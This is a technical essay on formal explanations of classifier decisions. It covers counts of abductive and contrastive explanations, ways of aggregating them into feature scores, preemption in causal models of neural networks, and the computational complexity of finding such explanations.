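A single decision can have many abductive and many contrastive explanations. In a majority vote of 21 inputs, all on, keeping any 11 on guarantees the result, and switching any 11 off overturns it. There are 352,716 ways to choose 11 inputs from 21, so the decision has 352,716 explanations of each kind.

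No classifier with 21 features can have more than 352,716 explanations of the same kind for one decision. Such explanations are subset-minimal, so none contains another, and Emanuel Sperner proved in 1928 how large a family of sets with this property can be. Suppose we put the 21 features in any order and build up a set by adding them one at a time. At most one explanation can appear along the way, because each set contains all the earlier ones. A particular set of s features appears in one out of every C(21, s) orders, where C(21, s) is the number of sets of that size. This number is never above 352,716, so each explanation appears in at least one 352,716th of all the orders. Since no two explanations appear in the same order, there can be at most 352,716 of them.

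The million explanations of the 20-pair decision do not contradict each other, but combining them does not produce another abductive explanation. If every a is on, the decision holds whatever values the b inputs take, and vice versa. The union of these two explanations also guarantees the decision, but half of its inputs are unnecessary, and an abductive explanation cannot contain unnecessary inputs.

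The probabilistic view can make this problem worse by tolerating some failures. Suppose each input is 0 or 1 with equal probability and δ is 0.75. We can then leave one pair free, because at least one of its inputs is 1 with probability 3/4. Each reason shrinks from 20 features to 19, but the number of reasons grows tenfold to 10,485,760, because there are 20 choices for the free pair and 2^19 ways to pick one input from each of the others.

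### Counts for trees and networks

In *On the Explanatory Power of Decision Trees*, Audemard, Bellart and colleagues (2021) prove that a single decision of a decision tree can have exponentially many abductive explanations, even counting only the smallest, although such trees have a reputation for being easy to interpret. A simple example is a tree that first tests a1. If a1 is on, it moves on to a2. If a1 is off, it tests b1 and outputs 1 if b1 is on and 0 if not. It treats each later pair the same way, and outputs 1 if every a is on. For 20 pairs, this takes only 40 tests. When all the inputs are on, the tree's decision has the same explanations as the 20-pair network's.

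The contrastive explanations of a tree are much easier to list, and Audemard and colleagues prove that finding all of them takes polynomial time. If the features are yes-or-no questions, we take each leaf with the other class, collect the features on its path whose actual values lead away from it, and then discard every set that contains another. A decision therefore never has more contrastive explanations than the tree has leaves.

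They trained ten trees on each of 90 datasets and counted the explanations for up to 100 instances per tree. To count abductive explanations without listing them, they wrote a logical formula with exactly one solution for each explanation and ran a program that counts solutions. The table's figures are medians, except in the third column.

| Data | Abductive | Abductive, highest count | Smallest abductive | Contrastive |
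|---|---|---|---|---|
| Compas (reoffending) | 16 | 444 | 2 | 13 |
| Recidivism | 10,387 | 9,734,080 | 2 | 54 |
| Spambase (email) | 15,712 | 2,535,069,312 | 4 | 50 |
| Digits 3 and 8 | 14,849,376 | 16,922,386,736,640 | 32 | 62 |

These numbers depend heavily on what counts as a feature. The boosted trees of Ignatiev and colleagues had only 16.4 abductive explanations per record on recidivism data. Both the models and the features differed from those of Audemard and colleagues, who turned every threshold in a tree into a separate yes-or-no feature, about 148 of them for recidivism, and let each one vary independently. Age above 30 and age above 40 would count as two features, and either might replace the other in a reason.

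There is good evidence that a large image network's decision about a single image can have several abductive explanations, though nobody has counted them all. In *One Explanation is Not Enough*, Shitole, Li and colleagues (2020) divided each of 50,000 ImageNet photographs into 49 patches and searched for minimal sets of patches that kept at least 90% of the network's confidence when everything else was masked. For 80% of the images, ten patches or fewer were enough. The paper reports an average of 1.87 sets per image if the sets may not overlap, and 4.51 if two sets may share one patch.

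These averages do not fit another of their tables, in which 79% of the images had exactly one set when no overlap was allowed, 15% had two and only 3% had three or four. Those figures would put the average near 1.2. It is safer to conclude that at least about a fifth of the images had several separate regions that were each enough. None of these regions has been proved to be enough, and Kelly and Chockler's ladybug patch shows that uncovering more of the photograph can undo such a result.

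More recent work supports the same conclusion. *Generating visual explanations from deep networks using implicit neural representations* (2025) describes a method that finds one important region, excludes it and looks for the next. For a photograph labelled "boat", the method found five regions, which included parts of the boat, the water and the sky. Across ImageNet, the precision of the regions, measured against an outline of the object, fell from 0.68 for the first to 0.30 for the third. Someone who saw only the first region would often miss the network's use of the background.

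Explanations are much more numerous when they use concepts instead of pixels. Canizales and colleagues found an average of 548 abductive and 1,602 contrastive explanations for each car that ResNet18 classified correctly. For satellite photographs of lakes that VGG19 mistook for pasture, the averages were 10,234 abductive and 665 contrastive. So either kind can be more numerous in practice, as in the two versions of the 20-pair network. The counts are rough because the searches were incomplete and relied on the assumption that restoring a concept never moves the prediction away from the original class.

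### Picking one reason

Choosing the smallest reason often narrows the options on real data. In the recidivism trees, a typical decision had 10,387 reasons but only two of the smallest size. Size doesn't help with the 20-pair network, where all 1,048,576 reasons have 20 features.

A short reason can still leave out something important. *Axiomatic Aggregations of Abductive Explanations* (Biradar, Izza and colleagues, 2023) describes a lender that approves anyone who is over 20 and wants the loan for education, anyone with a credit score above 700, and anyone with more than 50,000 in the bank. An applicant who meets all three conditions has three abductive explanations: her age and purpose together, her credit score, and her bank balance. Choosing the smallest explanation discards the first and leaves a tie between the other two.

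Another option is to let the reader's preferences decide, an idea Biradar and colleagues credit to a 2022 paper by Audemard's group. In the 20-pair network, a reader who prefers every a to every b gets only the reason {a1, …, a20}. This is reasonable if she understands those inputs better. But the a inputs play no larger role in the network's decision than the b inputs, so the choice reflects only her preference. Using preferences becomes dangerous when the institution being questioned states them. A college that admits Susan could always report that she passed the exam and had good grades, and never mention that the exam and her rich home town were also enough. Requiring the smallest reason would not prevent this, because both reasons have two features.

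### Describing all the reasons together

If choosing any single explanation is arbitrary, we can try to summarize the whole set. Audemard and colleagues call a feature necessary if it belongs to every abductive explanation and relevant if it belongs to at least one. For one handwritten digit with 19,115,685 abductive explanations, they found 6 necessary features and 94 relevant ones, few enough to show as a picture. By the duality theorem, changing any one necessary feature can be enough to overturn the decision.

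In the 20-pair network, however, no input is necessary and all 40 are relevant. The same is true of a very different network, which outputs 1 when at least 20 of its 40 inputs are on. The table compares the two networks when every input is on. The three rows just above the contrastive explanations are scores, explained below.

| | 20 pairs | Any 20 of 40 |
|---|---|---|
| Abductive explanations | 1,048,576 | 137,846,528,820 |
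| Features in each | 20 | 20 |
| Necessary features | none | none |
| Relevant features | all 40 | all 40 |
| Share of explanations that contain a given input | 1/2 | 1/2 |
| The same share, weighted by length | 1/40 | 1/40 |
| 1 / size of the smallest explanation with that input | 1/20 | 1/20 |
| Contrastive explanations | 20, with 2 features each | 131,282,408,400, with 21 features each |

Darwiche and Hirth summarize a decision's abductive explanations in its complete reason, the statement that at least one of them holds. For Greg, the college applicant with two abductive explanations, the complete reason is that he passed the exam and either had applied before or had work experience. They prove that the prime implicants of the complete reason are exactly the abductive explanations, so we can always recover the full list.

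They would also restrict the word "because". On their definition, a decision is made because of certain facts only if they are its only abductive explanation, so we cannot say that Greg was admitted because he passed the exam and had work experience. When a decision has several abductive explanations, they suggest using "even if" statements, which give one reason and show that there are others. For example, the 20-pair network would output 1 even if every b were off, because every a is on.

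For the 20-pair network, the complete reason is "(a1 or b1) and (a2 or b2) and …", which replaces a million sets with 20 short clauses. But this is the formula the network computes, so anyone who already knew it learns nothing. For the majority vote, a list of either kind of explanation has 352,716 entries, while "at least 11 of the 21 inputs are on" expresses the same thing in a few words. The length of a complete reason therefore depends on the language we write it in, and nobody has a general method for finding a short form for a large neural network.

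Each clause in the 20-pair formula is also a contrastive explanation, so by the duality theorem, listing those 20 pairs would serve equally well. This is the best of the proposed answers for this network, and for decision trees the list of contrastive explanations is always manageable. In the network with "and" and "or" exchanged, the abductive list is short instead. For the majority vote, both lists are too long to be useful.

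### Scores that combine every reason

Yu, Ignatiev and Stuckey (2023), in *On Formal Feature Attribution and Its Approximation*, score each feature by the share of a decision's abductive explanations that contain it, which they call formal feature attribution. In their example, a small tree model predicts a low income for a man, and the prediction has two abductive explanations: his education with his working hours, and his education with his marital status. Education therefore scores 1, and hours and marital status score 1/2 each. LIME and SHAP both gave weight to a fourth feature, his relationship to the household, which appears in neither abductive explanation.

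Even exact Shapley values can give weight to an input that is in no abductive explanation and no weight to an input that is in one. Marques-Silva (2023), in *Disproving XAI Myths with Formal Methods*, gives a classifier with four binary inputs and an instance, (0, 0, 1, 1), whose abductive explanations are {1, 2} and {2, 4}. Input 3 is in neither, but its Shapley value is 0.083, while that of input 4 is exactly 0. Input 3 has a nonzero value because it affects the classifier's output on some other instances, and Shapley values average over those.

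Biradar and colleagues compare three ways of combining abductive explanations into a score for each feature. The Holler–Packel index counts the explanations that contain the feature. The Deegan–Packel index adds up 1 divided by the number of features in each of those explanations. Both indices come from the study of voting power, and dividing them by the total number of explanations gives the plain and weighted scores of Yu and colleagues. The third, which they call the responsibility index, is 1 divided by the size of the smallest abductive explanation that contains the feature. The degree of responsibility in the causal theory, however, depends on contrastive explanations.

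For the applicant whose loan decision has three reasons, the Holler–Packel index scores all four features 1. The other two indices score her credit score and bank balance 1 each, and her age and purpose 1/2 each. Biradar and colleagues prove that each index is the only one that satisfies its own list of requirements, so the choice of index depends on which requirements one wants to satisfy.

They also prove that four requirements cannot all hold: interchangeable features score the same, a feature in no explanation scores 0, the scores add up to 1, and a feature's score depends only on the explanations that contain it. If {x} is the only abductive explanation, x must score 1. If {y} is the only other one, x and y must score 1/2 each. This violates the last requirement, because x's score has changed while the explanations that contain x have not.

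The weighted score of Yu and colleagues does add up to 1, so it cannot meet the last requirement, and this has odd consequences. Suppose a lender approves anyone who has a guarantor, and anyone who has both a job and at least one of nine kinds of savings account. An applicant has a guarantor, a job and all nine kinds of account. The guarantor alone is one reason for approval, and the job with any one of the accounts gives nine more, so the guarantor's share is 1/10. If the form had asked only whether she had any such account, there would have been two reasons and the guarantor's share would have been 1/2. Weighting the reasons by length gives the same two figures. *A Formal Framework for the Explanation of Finite Automata Decisions* (2026) calls formal feature attribution "unbiased", but that is true only if every abductive explanation deserves equal weight, and here the guarantor's share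 depends on how the form is worded.

Still, the three indices can reveal what LIME and SHAP miss. Biradar and colleagues tested the indices on a classifier built to deceive LIME. It predicted reoffending from race alone for realistic records, but from two harmless features for the unrealistic records that LIME generates. LIME never ranked race among the top three features, while the indices ranked it first for 84.5% to 92.1% of the records.

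Computing the scores exactly is difficult because it requires every abductive explanation. According to *Anytime Approximate Formal Feature Attribution* (2023), it remains hard even if we have every contrastive explanation. The paper recommends searching for contrastive explanations first, which also finds varied abductive ones, and later switching to searching for abductive ones directly.

For neural networks, computing even a sample of the explanations takes a long time. Izza and Marques-Silva (2024), in *Efficient Contrastive Explanations on Demand*, scored pixels by how often they occurred in 100 distance-restricted contrastive explanations per image. On one of their two networks, which classifies handwritten digits, finding a single explanation took almost ten minutes on average with 30 verifier processes running in parallel. Nobody knows what fraction of all such explanations those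 100 represent, or whether the rest would give similar scores.

These scores also have the same weakness as LIME and SHAP in the two-pair example. As the table shows, they cannot distinguish the 20-pair network from the one that needs any 20 of 40 inputs.

### A defect or a true report

Biradar and colleagues call the existence of several explanations a "major flaw" of the abductive approach. An applicant who hears only that her age and purpose were enough cannot tell whether her credit score mattered. Yu and colleagues similarly complain that a user with many explanations does not know which one to act on.

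The multiple answers reflect redundancy in the classifier itself. In the 20-pair network, a1 and b1 play exactly the same part, so a definition that returned only one of them would imply a difference that doesn't exist. *From Heatmaps to Structural Explanations of Image Classifiers* (2021) describes photographs where a small patch was enough for the network to recognize the object, but removing the patch did not lower its confidence. The paper attributes this to the network using several cues. Multiple minimal answers also occur outside classification. *Minimal Witness Reinforcement Learning* (2026) finds them in most nontrivial tasks of this general kind, including fault diagnosis.

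I find the reply convincing as a defence of the definition, but not of the common practice of reporting one explanation without mentioning the others. People also seem able to use more than one explanation. Shitole and colleagues gave 60 students ten questions about which of two partly covered photographs the network would classify more confidently. Students who saw a diagram of up to three sufficient regions, showing how confidence fell as patches were removed from each, answered 8.6 correctly on average. The groups who saw an ordinary heatmap averaged 5.4 and 5.3, hardly better than guessing.

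The test favoured the diagram, which showed the network's confidence for many partly covered versions of the same photograph. Students who saw only the sufficient regions did significantly worse than those who saw the whole diagram, so part of the benefit came from seeing how the regions depended on their patches. The full diagram also took longer to read than a heatmap.

A decision can have a huge number of abductive explanations even if the classifier doesn't have equally many ways of recognizing something. One digit in the experiments of Audemard and colleagues had 482,185,073,664 of them, but 39 independent pairs of interchangeable pixels would produce more than that.

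## Can a reason be read from inputs and outputs alone? Preemption and overdetermination

When either of two inputs is enough for a decision, each is an abductive explanation, even if the network computed the decision from only one of them.

Chockler and Halpern illustrate the problem with a story from the philosopher Ned Hall. Suzy and Billy both throw rocks at a bottle with perfect aim, and Suzy's rock gets there first and shatters it. Most people would say that Suzy's throw caused the bottle to break and Billy's didn't, although Billy's rock would have shattered it a moment later if Suzy hadn't thrown hers. This is preemption, in which two factors are each enough for the outcome, but one acts and keeps the other from acting. If both rocks had struck at the same moment, the case would have been symmetric overdetermination, in which both factors act.

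The causal model has a variable for each throw, one for each hit and one for the bottle. Suzy's rock hits if she throws. Billy's rock hits if he throws and Suzy's does not hit. (Chockler and Halpern's printed equation mistakenly ends with "Billy's does not hit"; *Searching for Actual Causes* (Reyd, Diaconescu and Dessalles, 2025) prints it correctly.) The bottle shatters if either rock hits. If we remove Suzy's throw, Billy's rock hits and the bottle still shatters. But Halpern's definition of an actual cause lets us hold other variables at their actual values, and Billy's rock did not hit. If we keep it from hitting and remove Suzy's throw, the bottle does not shatter, so her throw is a cause by itself.

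Chockler and Halpern adapt the story to two coupled pixels, each with its own power switch. Whenever the first pixel is on, it turns the second off, even if the second has power. A classifier labels the image "active" if either pixel is on. With both switches on, existing explanation programs would return the first pixel and leave out the second, but only because the second pixel is dark in the image. If the preemption happens inside the classifier instead, both inputs are on, so the image doesn't show that the second was preempted.

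### Two networks that compute "a or b"

Take two networks with binary inputs a and b and two hidden units each. Both output 1 if h1 + h2 is at least 0.5. The symmetric network has

h1 = ReLU(a), h2 = ReLU(b)

and the preemptive network has

h1 = ReLU(a), h2 = ReLU(b − a)

In the preemptive network, a plays Suzy's part: when it is on, it keeps b from switching on h2.

| a, b | Symmetric: h1, h2 | Total | Preemptive: h1, h2 | Total | Decision of both |
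|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0, 0 | 0, 0 | 0 | 0, 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 0, 1 | 0, 1 | 1 | 0, 1 | 1 | 1 |
| 1, 0 | 1, 0 | 1 | 1, 0 | 1 | 1 |
| 1, 1 | 1, 1 | 2 | 1, 0 | 1 | 1 |

The two networks make the same decision on every possible input, so they have the same abductive and contrastive explanations. The formulas that define these explanations contain only the set of possible inputs, the instance, its class and the function κ from inputs to classes. If two networks share all four, the same sets satisfy the formulas for both, and so the minimal sets are also the same. At (1, 1), holding a at 1 guarantees the decision, and so does holding b at 1, so both networks have the abductive explanations {a} and {b}. The decision changes only if both a and b change, so both networks have the contrastive explanation {a, b}.

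### What Halpern's definitions give

To apply the causal definitions, we treat h1 and h2 as variables in the model instead of leaving them implicit in the output equation. The input is (1, 1) throughout.

In the symmetric network, h1 and h2 are both 1. Setting a to 0 lowers h1 to 0, but h2 stays at 1 and the decision doesn't change. Holding other variables at their actual values doesn't change it either, because those values are all 1 and can only keep the total up. So a is not an actual cause by itself, and by symmetry neither is b. Setting both to 0 brings the total to 0 and changes the decision, so {a, b} is an actual cause. Each input is also a sufficient cause, because it is part of {a, b} and guarantees the decision in every context, while the empty set does not guarantee it.

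In the preemptive network, h1 is 1 and h2 is 0. Setting only a to 0 raises h2 to 1, so the decision stays the same. If we also hold h2 at its actual value of 0, the total falls to 0 and the decision changes, so a is an actual cause by itself.

Setting b to 0 leaves h1 at 1, so b is not a cause by itself. It isn't part of a larger cause either. The decision stays the same as long as a and h1 both stay at 1, so any set of changes that overturns it must include a or h1. But {a} is already a cause, and so is {h1}, since setting h1 to 0 leaves both hidden units at 0. A larger set that also contained b would therefore not be minimal.

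This also means that b is not a sufficient cause, even though b = 1 guarantees the decision in every context. b fails the condition that some member be part of an actual cause. Chockler and Halpern prove that this condition follows from the others if the features include everything the output depends on directly. Their theorem doesn't apply here because, once the hidden units are variables, the output depends directly on them and not on a and b.

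The goodness numbers from the causal theory reflect the same difference. Suppose each input is independently 0 or 1 with equal probability. In the preemptive network, b = 1 occurs in two contexts, and the decision is 1 in both. At (0, 1), b is an actual cause, because h1 is already off and switching b off also turns off h2. At (1, 1), b is not part of any cause. So α, the probability that b is part of a cause in these two contexts, is 1/2, while β, the probability that setting b to 1 gives decision 1, is 1.

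| At (1, 1) | Symmetric | Preemptive |
|---|---|---|
| Abductive explanations | {a}, {b} | {a}, {b} |
| Contrastive explanations | {a, b} | {a, b} |
| Actual causes among the inputs | {a, b} | {a} |
| Sufficient causes among the inputs | {a}, {b} | {a} |
| Goodness of a = 1 | (1, 1) | (1, 1) |
| Goodness of b = 1 | (1, 1) | (1/2, 1) |

Therefore, no method that uses only inputs and outputs can find the actual causes in every network. It would have to give these two networks the same answer, but the right answers differ. This limit applies to LIME, exact Shapley values, sampled rules and masking, which all use only inputs and outputs. Running the classifier more often would not help, because the table already lists every possible input.

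The example also extends to inputs anywhere between 0 and 1, but it needs a different symmetric network. The totals of the original two differ there: at a = b = 0.3 the symmetric total is 0.6 and the preemptive total is 0.3. The new symmetric network has four hidden units, ReLU(a), ReLU(b), ReLU(a − b) and ReLU(b − a), and outputs 1 if its total, half the sum of these units, is at least 0.5. This total is always the larger of a and b, as in the preemptive network, so the two networks agree on every input from 0 to 1. At (1, 1), lowering either input alone to 0 still leaves the new network's total at 0.5 or more, whatever else we hold fixed, so neither input is a cause by itself.

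### Cutting a hidden unit

The difference between the two wirings is real, because an experiment can detect it. If we force h1 to 0 at (1, 1), the symmetric network still has h2 at 1 and outputs 1, while the preemptive network has both units at 0 and outputs 0.

A small change to the wiring would make this test fail. Suppose h2 is ReLU(b − h1), so that the first hidden unit suppresses the second, as Suzy's hit prevents Billy's. Forcing h1 to 0 now raises h2 from 0 to 1, and the output stays at 1, just as in the symmetric network. We can tell the two networks apart by observing h2, which was already at 1 in the symmetric network, or by holding h2 at its original value while forcing h1 to 0, as Halpern's definition allows.

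Real networks contain such backups. *Missed Causes and Ambiguous Effects* (2024) cites "backup heads" and the "Hydra effect" as cases of preemption. In both, other components of a language model take over when researchers disable one. The paper argues that methods which disable one component at a time probably miss many causes. Preemption is easier to find than symmetric overdetermination, because researchers can disable a known component and see which others begin to matter. With symmetric overdetermination, disabling either component alone changes nothing, so researchers may have to search over sets of components without knowing where to start.

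### Abductive explanations over the hidden layer

Abductive explanations computed over hidden values, as on the internal view, can also separate the two networks, as Halpern's definitions do. In the symmetric network, h1 = 1 and h2 = 1 each guarantee the decision, so the explanations are {h1} and {h2}. In the preemptive network, h1 = 1 guarantees it but h2 = 0 does not, so the only explanation is {h1}. The result is the same whether the guarantee must hold for all combinations of hidden values or only for those that some input produces, because the counterexample to h2 = 0 being sufficient, with both units at 0, occurs at the input (0, 0).

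It matters which layer we choose. Suppose each network has a further unit after these two,

m = 1 − ReLU(1 − h1 − h2)

and outputs 1 if m is at least 0.5. At (1, 1), m is 1 in both networks, and {m} is the only explanation in both. The two paths have merged by then, and no explanation stated in terms of m can recover which of them was active. In a deep network, paths may merge and divide many times, so a single layer may be too late for one preemption and too early for another.

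### When the wiring matters

For many purposes the wiring is irrelevant. In both networks, b = 1 guarantees the decision, and reversing the decision requires switching off both inputs.

There is also a principled argument for ignoring a network's internal structure. Sundararajan, Taly and Yan (2017), in *Axiomatic Attribution for Deep Networks*, propose implementation invariance, the requirement that input features get the same scores in any two networks whose outputs match on every input. They reason that dividing credit for an output among the inputs does not involve how the network is built. Training may also produce different weights for the same function depending on its random starting point, and they consider it undesirable for the scores to depend on that. *Four Axiomatic Characterizations of the Integrated Gradients Attribution Method* (2023) notes that SHAP meets the requirement,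 while DeepLIFT and layer-wise relevance propagation, which pass scores back layer by layer, do not.

The example from Sundararajan and colleagues shows what they want to exclude. Their two networks are

f = ReLU(ReLU(x1) − 1 − ReLU(x2))

g = ReLU(ReLU(x1 − 1) − ReLU(x2))

These are equal everywhere, since they could differ only when x1 is below 1, and both are then 0. DeepLIFT compares each unit's value with its value at a reference input, here (0, 0), and passes credit back in proportion to the changes. At (3, 1), both outputs have risen from 0 to 1. In f, the total inside the outer ReLU has risen by 2, so each unit of change gets half a unit of credit, giving 1.5 to x1 and −0.5 to x2. In g, the first inner unit has risen by 2 and the total by 1, so x1 gets 2 and x2 gets −1. The credits differ only because the two networks subtract 1 at different points, which is hard to see as a difference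 in what x1 contributed. Their own method, integrated gradients, adds up the gradients along a straight line from the reference to the input and gives 1.5 and −0.5 for both.

Implementation invariance is a reasonable requirement for scores that describe a function, but it does not determine how to divide credit among the inputs. For the function min(x1, x2), with input (1, 3) and reference (0, 0), integrated gradients gives x1 all the credit, while Shapley values give each input half. Both methods are invariant, and Sundararajan and colleagues call the choice between them "somewhat subjective". They also say they have not addressed "the logic employed by the network". Preemption is part of that logic, so an invariant score and a causal judgment can both be right about the same decision.

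Ignoring a network's wiring can do harm when someone repairs it. Suppose that b is a real sign of disease on a scan and a is a printed marker from one hospital. To stop the network from responding to the marker, an engineer cuts h1, the unit that passes it on. The symmetric network then outputs 1 exactly when b is on, as intended. The preemptive network outputs 1 only when b is on and a is off, because a still suppresses h2, so it now misses the disease in every patient from that hospital. The engineer could not have foreseen this from the explanations of the original decisions, but could detect it from a contrastive explanation of the repaired network at (1, 1), where changing a alone reverses the decision.

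The wiring can also determine whether a stated reason is honest. Urbaniak and colleagues describe a bank that checks credit scores only for men and rejects everyone else outright. It refuses a woman with bad credit. As a function of gender and credit, the bank's rule approves only men with good credit, so her bad credit guarantees the refusal and is a correct abductive explanation of it. But the bank never checked her credit, so in the causal model she did not fail a credit check. If we hold that fixed and change her gender, the bank approves her, but changing her credit instead does not change the decision. Her gender is therefore an actual cause of the refusal, and her credit is not part of any actual cause.

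An inspector can prove discrimination here without the causal model, because the other abductive explanation is the applicant's gender, which means that the bank refuses every woman. But inputs and outputs cannot show that a letter saying "we refused you because of your credit" is false. A second bank that read both entries and refused anyone who was a woman or had bad credit would make the same decisions, and the same letter from that bank would be half true.

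### Which hidden variables to include

Causal verdicts have their own weakness, because they depend on which variables the model includes. If we include h1 in the model of the preemptive network but leave h2 inside the equation for the output, we can no longer hold h2 at 0. Setting a to 0 then no longer changes the decision, and {a, b} becomes an actual cause, so b is again part of a cause even though the network is unchanged. The choice of theory also matters. *On Preemption and Overdetermination in Formal Theories of Causality* (2017) defines overdetermination relative to a formal theory of causation, such as Halpern and Pearl's.

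In the example of a bottle and two rocks, the analyst has to judge which variables to include. A neural network comes with a list of units and exact equations for them, so an analyst who includes every unit has little left to choose. But a causal explanation in terms of thousands of units is unreadable, and if the analyst groups them into filters, layers or concepts, the grouping can determine whether a case counts as preemption. Analysts should therefore list the variables they used to compute a causal explanation of a network, just as they should report the ε of a local explanation.

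### Computing the causes

Deciding whether something is an actual cause is NP-complete, and a direct search has to try every set of variables to change together with every set to hold fixed. Reyd and colleagues offer two main ways to shorten the search. The first keeps a limited number of promising interventions and extends each by one variable at a time, either changed or held. It needs a hand-made rule to judge which are promising. The second works backwards from the outcome. In the preemptive network, it would first find that h1 is a cause when h2 is held at 0, then test the variable a with h2 still held at 0. Without that hold, switching off a would switch h2 on, and the search would miss that a is a cause.

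They tested both on a model of attackers trying to steal a computer's master key, where an earlier attacker's success preempts a later one's. With ten attackers (113 variables), the backward search found every actual cause in 1.2 seconds on average. It also found every actual cause in 300 random models with five to ten variables. Searching one level back from the outcome was enough for 28% of these models, and two levels was enough for 87%.

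Neither test involves a neural network. The backward search is fast when few variables feed directly into each variable, which is usually not the case in neural networks. In a fully connected network, each unit receives input from the whole previous layer. Even if that layer had only 50 units, each either on or off, the first step of an exact search would have to consider 2^50 combinations, about a quadrillion. Both methods also assume that each variable has a finite number of possible values, which is not true of a ReLU unit's output.

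Instead of a full search, Urbaniak and colleagues use a graded score called probabilistic causal impact. To compute it, a program repeatedly chooses some suspected causes to change and some other variables to hold at their actual values. For each choice, it runs the model twice with the same random noise, once with the suspected causes at their actual values and once with them changed. In its simplest form, the score is the probability that the outcome stays the same in the first run and changes in the second. They prove that, under certain conditions, the score is positive for every actual cause and for nothing else.

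For the woman at the bank, they used a version of the model in which the bank usually, but not always, follows its rules. SHAP gave her credit more weight than her gender, at 0.174 against 0.107. Their score also ranked credit higher when it held no variables fixed, at 0.240 against 0.210. When it could hold the failed-check variable at its actual value, the order reversed, to 0.263 for gender and 0.199 for credit. The improvement came from holding a variable inside the model fixed, as we would expect from the argument about the two networks.

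The larger test models combined up to several dozen copies of the story of the two throwers, with an outcome that required every bottle to break. Within an hour, the exact search could handle at most 17 variables, while sampling could handle up to between 73 and 145, depending on the settings. Sampling named the right thrower at least 85% of the time for models with up to about 60 variables according to one part of the paper, and up to between 73 and 89 according to another. Guessing would score 50%, since the program had to pick one of two throwers for each bottle. With equal numbers of samples, holding variables fixed raised the average score from 86.1% to 94.1%.

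This is an easy case because the copies don't interact. If a cause in a network shows up only when one rare combination of units is held fixed, sampling could miss that combination, and Urbaniak and colleagues acknowledge that finding it might then take as long as an exact search. The method also needs a causal model. A neural network's weights provide one, but even a small image classifier has more units than the largest test had variables.

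*Binary Spiking Neural Networks as Causal Models* builds such a model for networks that classify handwritten digits. It has one yes-or-no variable for each unit at each time step, and an equation for when the unit fires. But the explanations are abductive and mention only input pixels, and the paper leaves actual causes for future work. With 8 to 32 hidden units and weights of 0 or 1, an explanation contained 98 to 214 of the 784 pixels on average. The faster of two solvers took 3 to 8 minutes to find one, and the slower took 6 to 11 hours. By the argument above, any other network with the same outputs would have the same explanations, so the equations for the hidden units help the solver find explanations but don't affect what those explanations are.

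The paper compares these explanations with SHAP and finds that, on average, 47% of the pixels SHAP rated as relevant had no connection to the hidden layer. It attributes this to SHAP not using the network's internals. But a pixel without a connection cannot affect the output, so inputs and outputs are enough to show that it is irrelevant. Its exact Shapley value would be zero if pixels were varied independently. The share of unconnected pixels among those SHAP rated as relevant fell from 57% with 10,000 samples to 37% with a million, which suggests sampling error instead.

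## What a guarantee costs in computation and in length

A reason that mentions only input pixels can take hours to prove and may contain hundreds of pixels. Critics such as Kelly and Chockler prefer masking, which takes only seconds per photograph but proves nothing about inputs it has not tried. Marques-Silva, by contrast, calls it a misconception that problems that are hard in theory cannot be solved at scale. Satisfiability solvers routinely decide formulas with millions of variables, although satisfiability is hard in theory. Other researchers accept that ordinary networks are hard to explain, so they design networks that are easier to explain.

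### How hard the questions are

Complexity theory sorts problems by how fast the worst-case work grows with the size of the input. A problem is in P if some algorithm solves it in polynomial time, meaning that the work grows no faster than a fixed power of the input size. It is in NP if every "yes" answer has a certificate that we can check in polynomial time. "Can changing at most five features change the class?" is in NP, because the changed input is a certificate and checking it takes one run of the network. A problem is in coNP if every "no" answer has such a certificate. "Does this set of features guarantee the class?" is in coNP, because a single counterexample proves that it doesn't.

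Deciding whether some set of at most five features guarantees the class seems to be harder than either, because even checking a proposed set means solving a coNP problem. Problems of this form make up the class Σ₂ᴾ. The hardest problems in a class are called "complete" for it, and a fast algorithm for one of them would give a fast algorithm for every problem in the class. Nobody knows a polynomial-time algorithm for any NP-complete problem.

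Barceló, Monet and colleagues (2020) determined the computational complexity of these questions for three kinds of classifier with binary features in *Model Interpretability through the Lens of Computational Complexity*.

| Question | Decision tree | Linear model | ReLU network |
|---|---|---|---|
| Does this set guarantee the class? | P | P | coNP-complete |
| Can changing at most k features change the class? | P | P | NP-complete |
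| Do some k or fewer features guarantee the class? | NP-complete | P | Σ₂ᴾ-complete |
| With these features fixed, how many inputs get class 1? | P | #P-complete | #P-complete |

(#P is the class of problems that count certificates instead of asking whether one exists.)

Networks are hard to analyse because ReLU units can act as logic gates. On binary inputs, ReLU(x1 + x2 − 1) computes "x1 and x2", ReLU(1 − x) computes "not x", and each hidden unit of the two-pair network computes an "or", so we can turn any logical formula into a network of similar size. If such a network outputs 0 on some input, the empty set of features guarantees that class exactly when no input makes the formula true. Deciding whether a formula has no solution is the standard coNP-complete problem.

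Allowing exceptions makes the search harder. *The Computational Complexity of Understanding Network Decisions* (Wäldchen, Macdonald and colleagues, 2019) proves that deciding whether a δ-relevant set of at most k features exists is NP^PP-complete for any δ that is at least 1/2 and below 1. The "PP" part comes from having to check, for each candidate set, whether a probability reaches a threshold. Sampling makes this check manageable if errors are acceptable when the probability is very close to δ. But even then, unless P = NP, no polynomial-time algorithm can guarantee a set within a factor of d^(1−α) of the smallest size, where d is the number of features and α is any positive number. Returning all the features already guarantees a factor of d, so the best possible guarantee is hardly better than that.

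The smallest strict reason is also hard to approximate. *Explain Yourself, Briefly!* proves that when the guarantee holds within a bounded distance, even finding a reason within a factor of roughly the square root of the number of features of the smallest size is Σ₂ᴾ-hard. For 784 pixels this factor is about 28, so an algorithm that was off by that much could return 280 pixels when ten would do.

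In *Unifying Formal Explanations*, Bassan and colleagues show that the computational difficulty comes from explaining one decision at a time. When the random inputs come from a dataset, finding even a subset-minimal probabilistic reason for a single decision of a neural network is NP-hard. Unless P = NP, no polynomial-time algorithm can guarantee a reason within any constant factor of the smallest size, even if the dataset has only one row. With one row, testing a set takes a single run of the network, so the difficulty must come from the number of sets. Averaging over all instances, which already made deletion reliable, also makes it easier to find small sets. If the features are independent, a greedy algorithm then finds a contrastive set that is larger than the smallest one by at most a factor of about the logarithm of the number of rows.

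These theorems describe the worst case, as Barceló and colleagues acknowledge. A trained network may be much easier to explain than one built to encode a difficult formula. Marques-Silva's optimism has proved right for tree models, where solvers can often list every reason in seconds. His optimism has less support for neural networks, because the verifier could not resolve many of the queries about the digit network with 230,000 ReLU units.

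### Why a smallest reason takes more solver calls

The deletion algorithm calls the solver at most once per feature, because a feature that could not be dropped when tested never needs testing again. To prove that a reason is the smallest possible, the solver must also rule out every smaller set of features, including sets that share no features with that reason.

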